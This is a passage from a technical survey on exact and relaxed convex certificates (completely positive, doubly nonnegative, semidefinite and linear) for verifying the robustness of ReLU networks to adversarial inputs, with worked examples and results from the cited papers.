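Since y is the average of these runs with weights ξ_k², the objective q·y is an average of true margins and cannot be less than p*. This is another form of the lift to probability measures. The matrix M contains the first and second moments of a measure on runs of the network, while the min-max programme represents the atoms directly.

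The attack is harder to recover than in the min-max programme. Every run with positive weight in an optimal solution is still a worst-case attack, but y gives only the mean of these runs. Finding the individual runs requires a nonnegative factorisation of M.

### Factors with zero weight

The argument so far leaves out factors with ξ_k = 0, which have no corresponding run. Such a factor contributes to U but not to y, so it can't change an objective that is linear in y. It satisfies v·u_k = 0 for every linear equation, so one could move any distance in the direction u_k without violating the linear constraints.

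A bounded attack set rules these factors out. The input part of the factor is a direction in which one can move indefinitely without leaving X, so it must be zero when X is bounded. The two parts of each input are then equal, and since their product is zero, both are zero. The equation for the next layer then gives z⁺ − z⁻ = 0, and the same reasoning applies to z⁺ and z⁻ and to every later layer. The slack variables are also zero. So when X is a bounded polytope, the feasible matrices are exactly the weighted averages of lifted runs.

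Brown and colleagues obtain exactness from a much more general theorem. Burer (2009) proved in *On the copositive representation of binary and continuous nonconvex quadratic programs* that minimising any quadratic function subject to linear equations, over nonnegative and 0/1 variables, is equivalent to a completely positive programme. *A note on Burer's copositive representation of mixed-binary QPs* (2009) shows that when the feasible set is unbounded, the zero-weight factors add only limits of averages of lifted feasible points.

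Burer's extension to product constraints such as z⁺z⁻ = 0 requires every variable in such a product to be bounded on the set defined by the linear equations and nonnegativity alone. Without this condition, the reformulation can be inexact. For example, the minimum of −b² subject to a = 1, ab = 0 and a, b ≥ 0 is 0, because the constraints force b = 0. But the completely positive programme can add a factor with zero weight, a = 0 and arbitrarily large b, so its value is −∞.

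Brown and colleagues check the condition by propagating the input bounds forward through the network. This bounds the values the network can actually produce, but Burer's condition concerns the larger set that remains when the product constraint is dropped and only the linear constraints apply. In that set, z⁺ and z⁻ are unbounded, because both can grow by the same amount without changing their difference. The condition therefore fails as Burer states it, but the theorem of Brown and colleagues is still correct because the layer-by-layer argument proves it directly. Adding the propagated bounds to the programme as linear constraints would also satisfy Burer's condition.

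### What the doubly nonnegative relaxation gives up

Burer describes the difficulty of the original problem as "packaged" inside the cone. Keeping all the linear constraints but enlarging the cone can make the problem tractable. A matrix is doubly nonnegative if it is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries. Every completely positive matrix has both properties, and requiring only these turns the programme into a semidefinite one. This relaxation is the lowest level of Parrilo's hierarchy, which approaches the completely positive cone from outside. Burer puts the size of level r at roughly nʳ for matrices of order n, so only the lowest levels are practical.

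A positive semidefinite M still splits into factors, but these may have negative entries. The sum-of-squares calculation above doesn't depend on their signs, so each factor still satisfies every linear equation. The inequalities and the ReLU constraints now hold only for the sum of the factors and may fail for individual factors. For example, a slack variable can be negative in one factor as long as the others compensate.

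How much this matters is visible with a single input. Take the margin 1 − |x| on [−1, 1] again, where p* = 0. Split x into x⁺ − x⁻, so that |x| = x⁺ + x⁻, and let s = 1 − x and t = 1 + x be the slack variables. Suppose first that M only has to be positive semidefinite, with y ≥ 0. Then M may be the equal average of two "runs" far outside the attack set:

| | x⁺ | x⁻ | s | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
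| x = 10 | 10 | 0 | −9 | 11 |
| x = −10 | 0 | 10 | 11 | −9 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Every average is nonnegative, every linear equation holds and the average of x⁺x⁻ is zero. The objective is 1 − 10 = −9. Replacing 10 with larger numbers makes the objective arbitrarily negative, so this relaxation gives no lower bound.

Entrywise nonnegativity excludes this solution, because the entry of U for the product st is −99. In general that entry is the average of (1 − x)(1 + x), so if it is nonnegative, the average of x² is at most 1. Since the average of x⁺x⁻ is zero, (x⁺ + x⁻)² has the same average as x². The average of x⁺ + x⁻ is therefore at most 1 and the objective is at least 0, so the doubly nonnegative relaxation is exact here.

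The same mechanism works for any pair of linear inequalities. Multiplying two valid inequalities gives a valid quadratic inequality, and earlier semidefinite methods added these products explicitly. Brown and colleagues prove that entrywise nonnegativity already implies all such products, provided that each linear inequality has its slack variable and its pair of constraints.

### When the two cones differ

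Pfeffer and Samper (2021), in *The cone of 5×5 completely positive matrices*, recall Maxfield and Minc's proof that the completely positive and doubly nonnegative cones are equal if and only if the matrices have order at most four. Lifting a single unit's two parts together with the constant 1 gives a matrix of order three, so the doubly nonnegative cone describes it exactly. A gap can arise only when the matrix describes several units or constraints together.

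*Conic approach to quantum graph parameters using linear optimization* (2013) discusses a 5 × 5 matrix that is doubly nonnegative but not completely positive. With its five indices arranged in a circle, the matrix has 1 on the diagonal, (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618 for each pair of neighbours and 0 for every other pair. It is doubly nonnegative because its entries are nonnegative and its smallest eigenvalue is 0.

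Suppose the matrix had nonnegative factors. No factor could have positive entries at two indices that are not neighbours, since the matrix is zero there. Any three indices on the circle include such a pair, so each factor has at most two positive entries, a and b, at neighbouring indices. It contributes 2ab to the off-diagonal sum and a² + b² to the diagonal sum. Since 2ab ≤ a² + b², the off-diagonal sum would be at most the diagonal sum. But the off-diagonal sum is about 6.18 and the diagonal sum is 5.

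The completely positive cone is complicated even at order five. Pfeffer and Samper study the part of its boundary inside the doubly nonnegative cone. Some of the polynomials that describe this part have degree 320, and each would probably have about 10²⁴ terms. *The Difference Between 5×5 Doubly Nonnegative and Completely Positive Matrices* (2008) characterises the extreme doubly nonnegative matrices of that order, including the "bad" ones that are not completely positive.

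The relaxation can be exact even when the cones differ, as in the one-input example above, which has a matrix of order five. Exactness depends on whether some optimal matrix of the relaxation is completely positive, and that matrix can have any rank. Brown and colleagues solved the relaxation for a small network on the box [−1, 1]² and then searched numerically for a nonnegative factorisation of the solution. They found one with four factors, which correspond to the four corners of the box. Such a factorisation proves, up to numerical error, that the relaxation is exact, and it also gives the worst-case attacks.

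### The 2022 ablation

Brown and colleagues tested how much each group of constraints in the doubly nonnegative relaxation matters by removing one group at a time. They used 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden units and one output. They drew weights and biases uniformly from [−1, 1] and let each input range over [−1, 0.1]. They computed the exact minimum with a mixed-integer solver.

Removing entrywise nonnegativity of U produced relative errors between 243 and 51,000, which makes the bounds useless. This agrees with the one-input example, where the same omission removes the lower bound. Removing the squared versions of the network's equations was almost as damaging, with errors from 63 to 40,000. Removing the unsquared input constraints had the least effect, and the relaxation was sometimes still exact without them.

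The full relaxation was often exact and usually gave the best bound of the methods compared. The standard semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues was never exact on these networks, though the semidefinite methods of Batten and colleagues and of Fazlyab and colleagues sometimes were. All three had median gaps orders of magnitude larger than the full relaxation's. They still did much better than the versions of the full relaxation with constraints removed, because they include precomputed bounds on each unit, which partly replace the missing constraints.

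These networks are tiny and untrained, and exact search solves them easily. The experiment gives evidence about which constraints close the gap, but not about whether the gap stays closed in networks of useful size. Testing that requires a faster solver, since the matrix order grows with twice the number of units and general-purpose semidefinite solvers become slow at orders in the hundreds.

### Factorising the matrix

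The Burer–Monteiro method replaces a large n × n positive semidefinite matrix with a product RRᵀ, where R has only a few columns. The product is always positive semidefinite, so the solver no longer has to enforce that constraint, and the number of variables falls from about n²/2 to n times the number of columns. *An Overview of the Burer-Monteiro Method for Certifiable Robot Perception* (Papalia, Tian and colleagues, 2024) reports that such solvers handle matrices with tens of thousands of rows in seconds on a laptop when the problem has suitable structure.

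*On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) applied the two-column method to the standard semidefinite relaxation. Whenever that relaxation was tight, the solver reached the global optimum on its first attempt, within 80 iterations. In August 2026, researchers extended the method to the doubly nonnegative relaxation by requiring every entry of RRᵀ to be nonnegative.

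The factorised problem is nonconvex, so a solver may stop at a local minimum. The value there is only an upper bound on the relaxation's value, and we can conclude nothing about the network from it until we separately prove that the minimum is global.

Duality can supply that proof. Write ⟨A, B⟩ for the sum of the entrywise products of two matrices, and let the relaxation minimise ⟨Q, M⟩ subject to ⟨Aᵢ, M⟩ = bᵢ, with M doubly nonnegative. Choose a multiplier μᵢ for each equation and a matrix K of nonnegative multipliers for the entries of M, and define

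S = Q − Σᵢ μᵢAᵢ − K.

Then every feasible M satisfies

⟨Q, M⟩ = Σᵢ μᵢbᵢ + ⟨K, M⟩ + ⟨S, M⟩.

If S is positive semidefinite, the last two terms are nonnegative, so Σᵢ μᵢbᵢ is a lower bound on the relaxation's optimal value and hence on p*. If both terms are also zero at M = RRᵀ, the solver's point attains the bound and is globally optimal.

### Why the multipliers are not unique

In many robotics problems the certificate is easy to compute. The multipliers at the solver's point must satisfy the linear equations SR = 0. Papalia and colleagues explain that the solution is unique exactly when the gradients of the constraints are linearly independent (LICQ). One then solves for the multipliers, forms S and checks whether it is positive semidefinite. If it isn't, the point is not optimal, and an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue gives a direction for continuing the search with an extra column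 in R.

LICQ fails for the doubly nonnegative relaxation because many entries of RRᵀ are zero at once. The entry in row i and column j is the inner product of rows i and j of R, so if both rows are zero, the entry's gradient is zero and its multiplier can take any nonnegative value. At a solution that represents a single run, at least one of the two parts of every unit is zero, so a network with 13 units, counting inputs and outputs, has at least 78 such multipliers. Pairing each equation with its square also makes LICQ fail, because the sum of squares used in the exactness proof is a combination of each pair's constraints, and its gradient is zero wherever the sum is zero.

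Each choice of the free multipliers gives a different S, which may be positive semidefinite for only some choices. If the multipliers the solver returns fail this test, the result is inconclusive. Finding multipliers that pass is itself a semidefinite problem, which Papalia and colleagues expect to take about as much computation as the original. They describe the same conflict in robotics, where methods that reject outliers have so far needed redundant constraints, lost LICQ and been unable to benefit from the factorisation.

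### Searching for a certificate

The August 2026 method solves a convex problem to find the valid multipliers that maximise the smallest eigenvalue of S. If that maximum is at least zero, the point is globally optimal for the relaxation. Because a numerical solver meets the optimality conditions only approximately, the search allows small violations of them, sized according to the errors in the solver's own multipliers.

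A negative result would prove that the point is not optimal if the relaxation had a Slater point, but the paired constraints rule one out. For the vector w made of v and −c, the sum-of-squares calculation gives wᵀMw = 0 for every feasible M, so no feasible matrix is positive definite. Burer observes this for the completely positive programme and notes that it also holds for any semidefinite relaxation. Without a Slater point, the relaxation may have an optimal solution but no multipliers that prove its optimality exactly.

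If the smallest eigenvalue of S is slightly negative, say −δ, and no feasible matrix has a trace above T, then Σᵢ μᵢbᵢ − δT is still a valid lower bound. If the margin is comfortable, this bound may be enough to certify the network, even though it doesn't show whether the solver's point is optimal.

### What the 2026 experiments found

The experiments used the same kind of random network and the same input box as the 2022 ablation. On networks with ten hidden units, the two-column solver reached the global optimum of the relaxation in 95% of queries, and the eigenvalue search certified each of those cases. Further tests used either a wider single hidden layer or several layers of four units, with 100 random networks for each architecture. The doubly nonnegative relaxation matched exact search in all but two instances. The standard semidefinite relaxation's bounds became steadily looser as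 the networks grew.

The solver was less reliable than the relaxation. Depending on the architecture, it found the relaxation's global optimum in 84 to 100% of the queries and stopped at a local minimum in the rest. No suboptimal point received a certificate. In 0.075% of the queries, the solver's value agreed with exact search but there was no certificate because the interior-point solver used for the eigenvalue search timed out. For the standard relaxation, adding columns to R until the certificate succeeds can fix failures at local minima, but no comparable guarantee exists yet for the doubly nonnegative relaxation.

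The speed comparison used artificial networks with k inputs, k hidden layers of k units and k outputs. All weights were 1, all biases were 0 and the attack set was a single point. The factorised solver was slower than a direct interior-point solve on the smallest networks, but its running time grew much more slowly. The direct solve ran out of memory at k = 11 (143 units). With only one allowed input there is no attack to search for, so the test measures how the solver scales with network size but gives little evidence of how often it would find the optimum on a large network.

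The factorised solver can produce a value for a larger network, but not yet the proof that turns this value into a robustness certificate. The proof comes from the eigenvalue search, which in these experiments was a semidefinite programme of the same order as the relaxation, solved by an interior-point method. The search therefore has the same limit that the factorisation was meant to avoid. It can stop as soon as it finds any positive semidefinite S, so algorithms that need less computation may be possible.

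## The case for semidefinite relaxation: when the solution has rank one

The standard semidefinite relaxation of a ReLU network has far fewer constraints than the doubly nonnegative one, but it usually leaves a gap. If its solution matrix has rank one, the gap is zero and the matrix contains the worst-case attack. Conditions that guarantee a rank-one solution would therefore give exact certificates in polynomial time. Researchers have proved such conditions only for networks with one hidden layer, and the best-known results concern a different problem from certification.

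### Lifting a single ReLU

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from the fact that z = ReLU(x) exactly when

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z(z − x) ≤ 0.

The first two inequalities put z at or above both 0 and x, so the product z(z − x) cannot be negative. The third then makes the product zero, which means that z equals 0 or x. (Raghunathan and colleagues write the third condition as an equation, which is equivalent for numbers.)

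Only the third condition is nonconvex. To lift it, let X, Y and Z stand for x², xz and z², and let G be the matrix with rows (1, x, z), (x, X, Y) and (z, Y, Z). The three conditions become z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and Z ≤ Y, all linear in G. X, Y and Z equal x², xz and z² exactly when G is positive semidefinite and has rank one. Dropping the rank condition leaves a semidefinite programme. Limits a ≤ x ≤ b on the input become X ≤ (a + b)x − ab, because (x − a)(x − b) ≤ 0. For a whole network, one matrix holds the products of all inputs and hidden units.

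A geometric picture shows what the relaxation gives away. Every positive semidefinite matrix is a table of inner products between vectors. For G, these are a unit vector e, a vector u in place of x and a vector v in place of z. The number x is now u·e, the component of u along e, while X is the squared length of u. The condition Z ≤ Y says that ‖v‖² ≤ u·v, which is the same as

‖v − u/2‖ ≤ ‖u‖/2.

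So v lies in the ball whose diameter runs from 0 to u. The two linear conditions cut off the lower part of this ball and leave a spherical cap. The highest point of the cap in the direction e gives the largest possible output,

z = (x + √X)/2.

The true output is ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, so the relaxation in effect replaces |x| with √X. Positive semidefiniteness guarantees only that √X is at least |x|. The bound is good when other constraints keep X close to x², so the limits on the inputs and hidden units matter so much.

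### The relaxation on the two-unit network

The two-unit network from the first section, with margin 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), is also an example that Raghunathan and colleagues use. On the box [−1, 1]², the formula above bounds the sum of the two ReLU terms by

x₁ + (√X₊ + √X₋)/2,

where X₊ and X₋ stand for the squares of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. These two squares add up to twice the sum of the squares of x₁ and x₂, so X₊ + X₋ ≤ 4. The square roots then add up to at most 2√2, and the whole expression is at most 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. The relaxation attains this value, so its lower bound on the margin is about 0.09. That is enough to certify the network, although p* = 0.5. A linear relaxation that treats the two units separately gives −0.5 and fails. On the box [−r, r]², the semidefinite bound certifies the network up to r ≈ 1.04, against a true limit of 1.25.

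The semidefinite relaxation's advantage over the linear one comes from the interaction between units. The linear relaxation is at least as tight for a single unit, but the semidefinite relaxation can be much tighter for many units. Raghunathan and colleagues consider d inputs between −1 and 1 and m hidden units with random weights of +1 or −1, and bound the sum of the hidden outputs from above. The linear bound is at least md/2, while the semidefinite bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m. When m = d, the linear bound is larger by a factor that grows like √d.

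They also tested the relaxation on three networks that recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, against an adversary who may change each pixel by up to 0.1. Two networks had a single hidden layer of 500 units. Their developers had trained one to do well under a certificate based on gradients and the other under a certificate based on linear programming. The third had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units, and Raghunathan and colleagues trained it on a mix of ordinary and adversarial examples, without a certificate. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test images on which an attack succeeded and the percentage that each method failed to certify.

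| Training | Attack succeeded | No semidefinite certificate | No linear certificate | No gradient certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient certificate | 15 | 20 | 97 | 35 |
| Linear certificate | 18 | 20 | 22 | 93 |
| Ordinary and adversarial examples | 9 | 18 | 100 | not applicable |

The true error lies between the first two columns of numbers. The linear and gradient certificates are useful only on networks trained for them, while the semidefinite certificate works on all three networks. The semidefinite certificate took about 25 minutes per image, compared with five for the linear one. In the deepest network, it also depended on bounds on the hidden units, which Raghunathan and colleagues computed by passing intervals forward through the weights. Without these bounds, more than 90% of the images had no certificate.

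### What a rank-one solution provides

If the optimal matrix has rank one, its entries are exact products of the network's variables, and its first column contains the values from a run of the network on an allowed input. The margin on that run equals the relaxation's value, which is also a lower bound on p*, so the gap is zero and the input is a worst-case attack.

In practice, the rank-one solution must also be the only solution, because when several matrices are optimal, an interior-point solver converges to one of the highest rank among them. The margin 1 − |x| on [−1, 1], with |x| written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), is again an example. The relaxation's bound is 1 − √X with X ≤ 1, so its minimum is 0, which is exact. Any x between −1 and 1 is compatible with X = 1. The solutions at x = −1 and x = 1 include rank-one matrices, but the solver returns x = 0, where the matrix has higher rank.

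In this case the certificate still holds, but the solution no longer provides the attack. Zhang's *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* nevertheless calls a relaxation tight only if it has a unique solution of rank one, so its theorems guarantee both the value and the attack.

### Zhang's least-squares problem

The attack problem that motivates Zhang exchanges the objective and the constraint of the certification problem. It asks for the smallest change to a given input x̄ that makes the margin zero or negative. The theorems concern a modified version, which Zhang calls the least-squares restriction:

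minimise ‖x − x̄‖ subject to ‖f(x) − t‖ ≤ ρ.

Here f(x) is the output vector of the last hidden layer and t is a target for it. The adversary must move f(x) into the ball of radius ρ around t, rather than cross the decision boundary at any point.

The two problems are connected because one can place the ball inside the region of hidden outputs that the network misclassifies. Every solution of the modified problem is then an attack, but perhaps not the smallest, so its distance from x̄ is an upper bound on the smallest adversarial change. A certificate needs a lower bound. As ρ grows, the ball fills the misclassified region and this upper bound approaches the smallest adversarial change. Even in this limit, the relaxation of the modified problem can be exact when the relaxation of the original problem is not.

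The two-unit network shows that the distinction matters. Zhang describes the certificate as generally exact for networks with one hidden layer. This network has one hidden layer, but the relaxation of its margin has a gap of about 0.41.

### One neuron: from a cap to a hyperbola

For one neuron, the modified problem is to minimise |x − x̄| subject to |ReLU(x) − t| ≤ ρ. The lifted version is to find the vector u closest to x̄e such that some v in the spherical cap of u lies within ρ of te. Zhang solves this as two projections.

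The first finds the point of the cap closest to te. If te lies above the cap, the shortest path points towards the centre of the ball, u/2, and has length ‖te − u/2‖ − ‖u‖/2. Requiring this length to be at most ρ and doubling both sides gives

‖u − 2te‖ − ‖u‖ ≤ 2ρ.

This limits the difference between the distances from u to the points 0 and 2te. When t > ρ, the boundary is one branch of a hyperbola with those two points as its foci. The branch curves around 0, with its tip at (t − ρ)e. The allowed vectors u lie outside the branch, so the region they form is not convex.

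The second step projects x̄e onto that region. If x̄e lies outside the branch already, or inside but near the tip, the closest allowed vector is on the axis. All the vectors then point along e, G has rank one and the relaxation is exact. If x̄e lies deep inside the branch, the sides are closer than the tip, and the projection leaves the axis. Zhang's theorem states that the relaxation is exact if and only if

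ρ ≥ |t| or ρ < t / (1 − min{0, x̄/t}).

Let the target be t = 1 and the given input x̄ = −1. For ρ < 1, the neuron has to output at least 1 − ρ, so the nearest input that works is x = 1 − ρ, at a distance of 2 − ρ. For ρ ≥ 1, the output at x̄ is 0, which is already within ρ of the target, so the distance is zero. The theorem shows that the relaxation is exact for ρ < 0.5 and for ρ ≥ 1, and loose for 0.5 ≤ ρ < 1.

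In that range, the projection gives a relaxation value of √(3(1 − ρ²)). At ρ = 0.5 this is 1.5, which equals the true distance, so the gap opens just above 0.5. At ρ = 0.8 the relaxation gives 1.04, but the true distance is 1.2. The relaxation's solution gives the input −0.28, for which the neuron outputs 0 and misses the target by 1. As ρ approaches 1, the relaxation's value falls to 0 while the true distance approaches 1. The range of ρ where the relaxation is loose widens as x̄ moves further below zero, and for x̄ = −9 it begins at 0.1.

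### One layer

With a full hidden layer ReLU(Wx), each unit contributes its own hyperbola, and the inputs must satisfy all of them together. Zhang has sufficient conditions for this case but no complete characterisation. The relaxation is exact if either of the following holds:

- ρ ≥ ‖ReLU(Wx̄) − t‖
- ρ < t_min / (2(1 + κ)) and ‖Wx̄ − t‖∞ < t_min² / (2ρκ)

Here t_min is the smallest entry of the target, ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of a vector, and κ is an upper bound, computed from the weights, on the condition number of WWᵀ (the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest).

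Both conditions describe easy problems. Under the first, x̄ already lies in the target ball, so the answer is zero. Under the second, ρ is less than a quarter of t_min, so every hidden unit must be active for its output to come within ρ of its target. ReLU(Wx) then equals Wx for all allowed inputs, and the constraint becomes ‖Wx − t‖ ≤ ρ, which is convex. An ordinary convex solver could find the attack without any lifting. The theorem shows that the relaxation is exact in these cases, but it does not identify a nonconvex problem that semidefinite programming makes tractable.

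### Why a second layer opens a gap

For deeper networks, the only exactness result covers the trivial case in which x̄ already reaches the target. Zhang uses a network that applies ReLU twice to one number to explain why a much broader result is unlikely. The second ReLU doesn't affect the network's output, since ReLU(ReLU(x)) = ReLU(x), but it changes the relaxation.

For a fixed middle vector v and a negative x̄, the closest suitable u is ‖v‖ − x̄·cos θ away from x̄e, where θ is the angle between v and e. Tilting v away from e reduces the second term. With one layer, v must stay in the ball of radius ρ around te, and for small ρ any tilt increases ‖v‖ by more than it reduces the second term. With two layers, v only has to stay outside a hyperbola, along which its length grows more slowly, so tilting starts to reduce the total distance sooner.

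Solving both relaxations for t = 1 and x̄ = −1 gives the following distances.

| Radius ρ | True distance | Relaxation, one layer | Relaxation, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.76 |
| 0.4 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.43 |
| 0.6 | 1.40 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 0.45 |

With two layers, the relaxation is loose for every ρ between 0 and 1. The true problem is the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from relaxing twice.

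### Zhang's experiments

Zhang tested this pattern on MNIST by solving the relaxation for the first layer of a network, then for the first two, and so on. One network had three layers of 50 units and took images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. The other had two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units, and took full-size images. Each setting had 1,000 instances, in which the target was the hidden output for a different image. A solution counted as rank one if its largest eigenvalue was more than 1,000 times the second largest.

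On the convolutional network, the relaxation succeeded in 100% of instances with one layer and in none with two or more. On the smaller network, it was also generally tight for one layer and loose for several, with most one-layer failures at intermediate radii. The theorem does not cover these results, because both first layers have more units than inputs, so WWᵀ has no inverse and the second condition cannot hold. Solving an instance took 5 to 20 minutes on the smaller network with a general-purpose solver, and 15 to 60 minutes on the convolutional network with the two-column factorisation described above.

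Zhang also approached the original attack problem by enlarging the target ball, on a network with a single layer of 50 units. The relaxation was exact for ρ between 0.07 and 0.4 and again from 60 upwards, but loose in between. Where it was loose, the input it produced missed the target ball but always fooled the classifier, so a loose relaxation can still be a good way to search for attacks.

### Exactness for the margin itself

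Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, address a problem closer to certification. They study DeepSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019. For a chosen direction c, DeepSDP searches for the largest d such that c·f(x) ≥ d for every x in the attack set. If c is the direction of the margin, this is the certification problem up to a constant. DeepSDP is the dual of a semidefinite relaxation much like the standard one, with optional extra constraints that link pairs of units. Azuma and colleagues leave these out because an exact relaxation stays exact when valid constraints are added.

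They give three results, all for one hidden layer and without experiments. For a single neuron ReLU(x + b) on an interval, the relaxation is exact if the midpoint of the interval is at least −b. For a box and an identity weight matrix, each unit has its own input, so the problem splits into single neurons and the same condition applies to each. In the third and much stronger result, they state that the relaxation is exact for any weights when the attack set is an ℓ2 ball.

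This third theorem is false as stated. One counterexample is a single neuron with weight 1 and no bias on the interval from −2.5 to 0.5, a ball of radius 1.5 around −1. The largest true output is 0.5, but the relaxation permits x = 0.125 with X = 1, for which the formula (x + √X)/2 gives 0.5625. The proof fails because it replaces the hidden vectors with their projections onto e while holding fixed some coefficients that depend on those vectors.

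A result this general would also imply P = NP. A layer of 2m units can compute |w₁·x| + … + |w_m·x|, and the maximum of this sum over the unit ball is the length of the longest vector of the form ±w₁ ± … ± w_m. Finding that length is NP-hard because one special case is dividing a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

The relaxation can still be exact on a ball for some networks, including the two-unit network that has a gap on the square. On the unit disc inside that square, x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1, so the earlier calculation bounds the ReLU terms by 2 instead of 2.41. The input (1, 0) attains this bound, so the relaxation returns the true minimum margin of 0.5.

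### Scaling up without exactness

Recent work on larger networks aims for bounds tight enough to certify robustness. In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer and colleagues replace the usual series of programmes, one for each rival class, with a single programme. They add a 0/1 variable for each rival, exactly one of which equals 1, and prove that the resulting quadratic problem has the same minimum as the worst of the separate problems. They then relax it to a semidefinite programme, but do not prove that this relaxation is exact. They shrink the programme by removing hidden units that are always on or always off for the allowed inputs. Removing the always-on units replaces some equations with inequalities, which weakens the bound.

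The benefit of the new method depends on the number of classes. On a nine-layer MNIST network with 100 units per layer, it certified 25 of 96 correctly classified images in an average of 98 minutes each. An older method, which runs one programme per rival class, certified 41 in about nine minutes each. With 200 units per layer and a smaller perturbation, the new method certified 71 of 100 images and the older one 56, although the older one was faster. On a network for the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 dataset, Boyer and colleagues certified 121 of 139 images with the new method in about 35 minutes each. The older method needed 20 hours for the single image they tried.

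*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scales to much larger networks by applying the semidefinite relaxation to one layer at a time. It builds on bound propagation, a fast technique that constructs a linear lower bound g·x + h on the network's margin. Existing versions enclose an ℓ2 ball in a box, whose corners in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. SDP-CROWN keeps the slope g but uses the relaxation to compute a better offset h, adding one parameter per layer.

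For a function c·ReLU(x) on a ball of radius ρ around zero, they prove that the best offset for a given slope is

h = −ρ‖min(c − g, g, 0)‖₂,

with the minimum taken entry by entry. The relaxation finds exactly this value. The problem is easy because no weight matrix mixes the inputs. Each coordinate does most damage when it is positive, negative or zero, whichever is worst, and the ball then limits only their combined length. The box version uses the sum of the absolute entries instead of the ℓ2 norm, which can make the offset √n times as large. For −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on the unit disc, with a slope of −1/2 in each direction, the offset improves from −1 to −0.71. The resulting lower bound rises from −1.71 to −1.41, which is the true minimum.

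This exactness does not carry over to balls centred elsewhere or to several layers, where the evidence is experimental. The largest network tested, a CIFAR-10 image classifier, had about 65,000 units and 2.47 million parameters. For ℓ2 perturbations of up to 8/255, the method certified 63.5% of 200 images, taking an average of 73 seconds each. An attack showed that no method could certify more than 72.5%. Ordinary bound propagation certified 2.5%, and a simple bound that multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants certified 47.5%. The simple bound did well partly because Chiu and colleagues had retrained all the networks to have small Lipschitz constants.

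A full semidefinite relaxation could be run on only one of the nine networks tested, a small one for MNIST. The relaxation certified 53% of the images, and the attack showed that at most 54% could be certified. It took about 18 minutes per image, while SDP-CROWN took 2.5 seconds and certified 32.5%.

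## The case that exactness needs case splitting: limits of linear relaxations

The strongest general-purpose verifiers use linear relaxations, which are often looser than semidefinite ones but much faster to compute. These verifiers then split the problem into cases to close the gap between the relaxed bound and the exact value. Researchers who defend this approach argue that a linear relaxation of a general network leaves a gap unless it describes all the layers together, which is impractical. Case splitting always closes the gap eventually, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

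### The triangle relaxation

Suppose the input z of a ReLU unit can range from l to u, with l < 0 < u. The graph of y = ReLU(z) then consists of two line segments that meet at the origin. The smallest convex set that contains them is the triangle

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper side of the triangle touches the graph only at the two ends of the range. The error is largest at z = 0, where it equals u|l|/(u + |l|). A unit is stable if its input cannot change sign. Its graph is then a single segment, so it needs no relaxation. The triangle relaxation replaces every unstable unit with its triangle and keeps the linear layers as they are, so the resulting problem is a linear programme.

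In the two-unit network, with margin 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on [−1, 1]², each unit's input ranges from −2 to 2, so the upper side of each triangle is y ≤ z/2 + 1. At x = (1, 0), both units receive 1 and should output 1, but the triangles allow both to output 1.5, which gives a margin of 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. This is the lowest margin the relaxation allows, because the two upper limits add up to x₁ + 2, which is at most 3.

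The relaxation returns −0.5 although p* = 0.5, so it fails to certify a robust model. On the box [−r, r]², the bound is 2.5 − 3r, so the triangle relaxation certifies the network up to r ≈ 0.83. The semidefinite relaxation certifies it up to 1.04, and the true limit is 1.25.

### Splitting on the sign of a unit

A unit becomes stable once we fix the sign of its input. The inputs of the two units are z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. The table gives the triangle relaxation's bound in each case.

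| Case | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| No split | −0.5 |
| z₁ ≤ 0 | 0.5 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | −0.5 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 | 0.5 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | 0.5 |

Splitting on the first unit alone does not help in the worst case. At the corner (1, 1), that unit receives 2, the end of its range, where the triangle was already exact. All the error there comes from the second unit, which receives 0, but the relaxation lets it output 1. Recomputing the range of z₂ doesn't help either, because z₂ still runs from −2 to 2 when z₁ ≥ 0. Splitting on both units removes the error and gives 0.5.

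Three final cases cover all four sign patterns. The case z₁ ≤ 0 covers two of them and already has a nonnegative bound, so it needs no further split. Case splitting succeeds in practice mostly by closing cases early in this way.

One can also split the box itself. The half with x₁ ≤ 0 gets a bound of about 1.17, and each of the two quarters with x₁ ≥ 0 gets a bound of exactly 0. The overall bound of 0 is just enough for a certificate, but it is below the true minimum because the cuts run along the axes, while the units switch on and off along the diagonals.

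### The single-neuron barrier

The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU unit, so no method that relaxes units one at a time can do better. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that this limit applies to a large family of seemingly different verifiers, including methods that work with the dual problem. They then measured how much precision these verifiers lose because of it.

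The measurement took a lot of computation because each triangle depends on the range of its unit's input. Finding the tightest ranges meant solving two linear programmes for every hidden unit, one for each end of the range. Programmes for units in the same layer can run in parallel, but the layers must be processed in order. One more programme per rival class then bounds the margin. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes and used more than 22 years of processor time.

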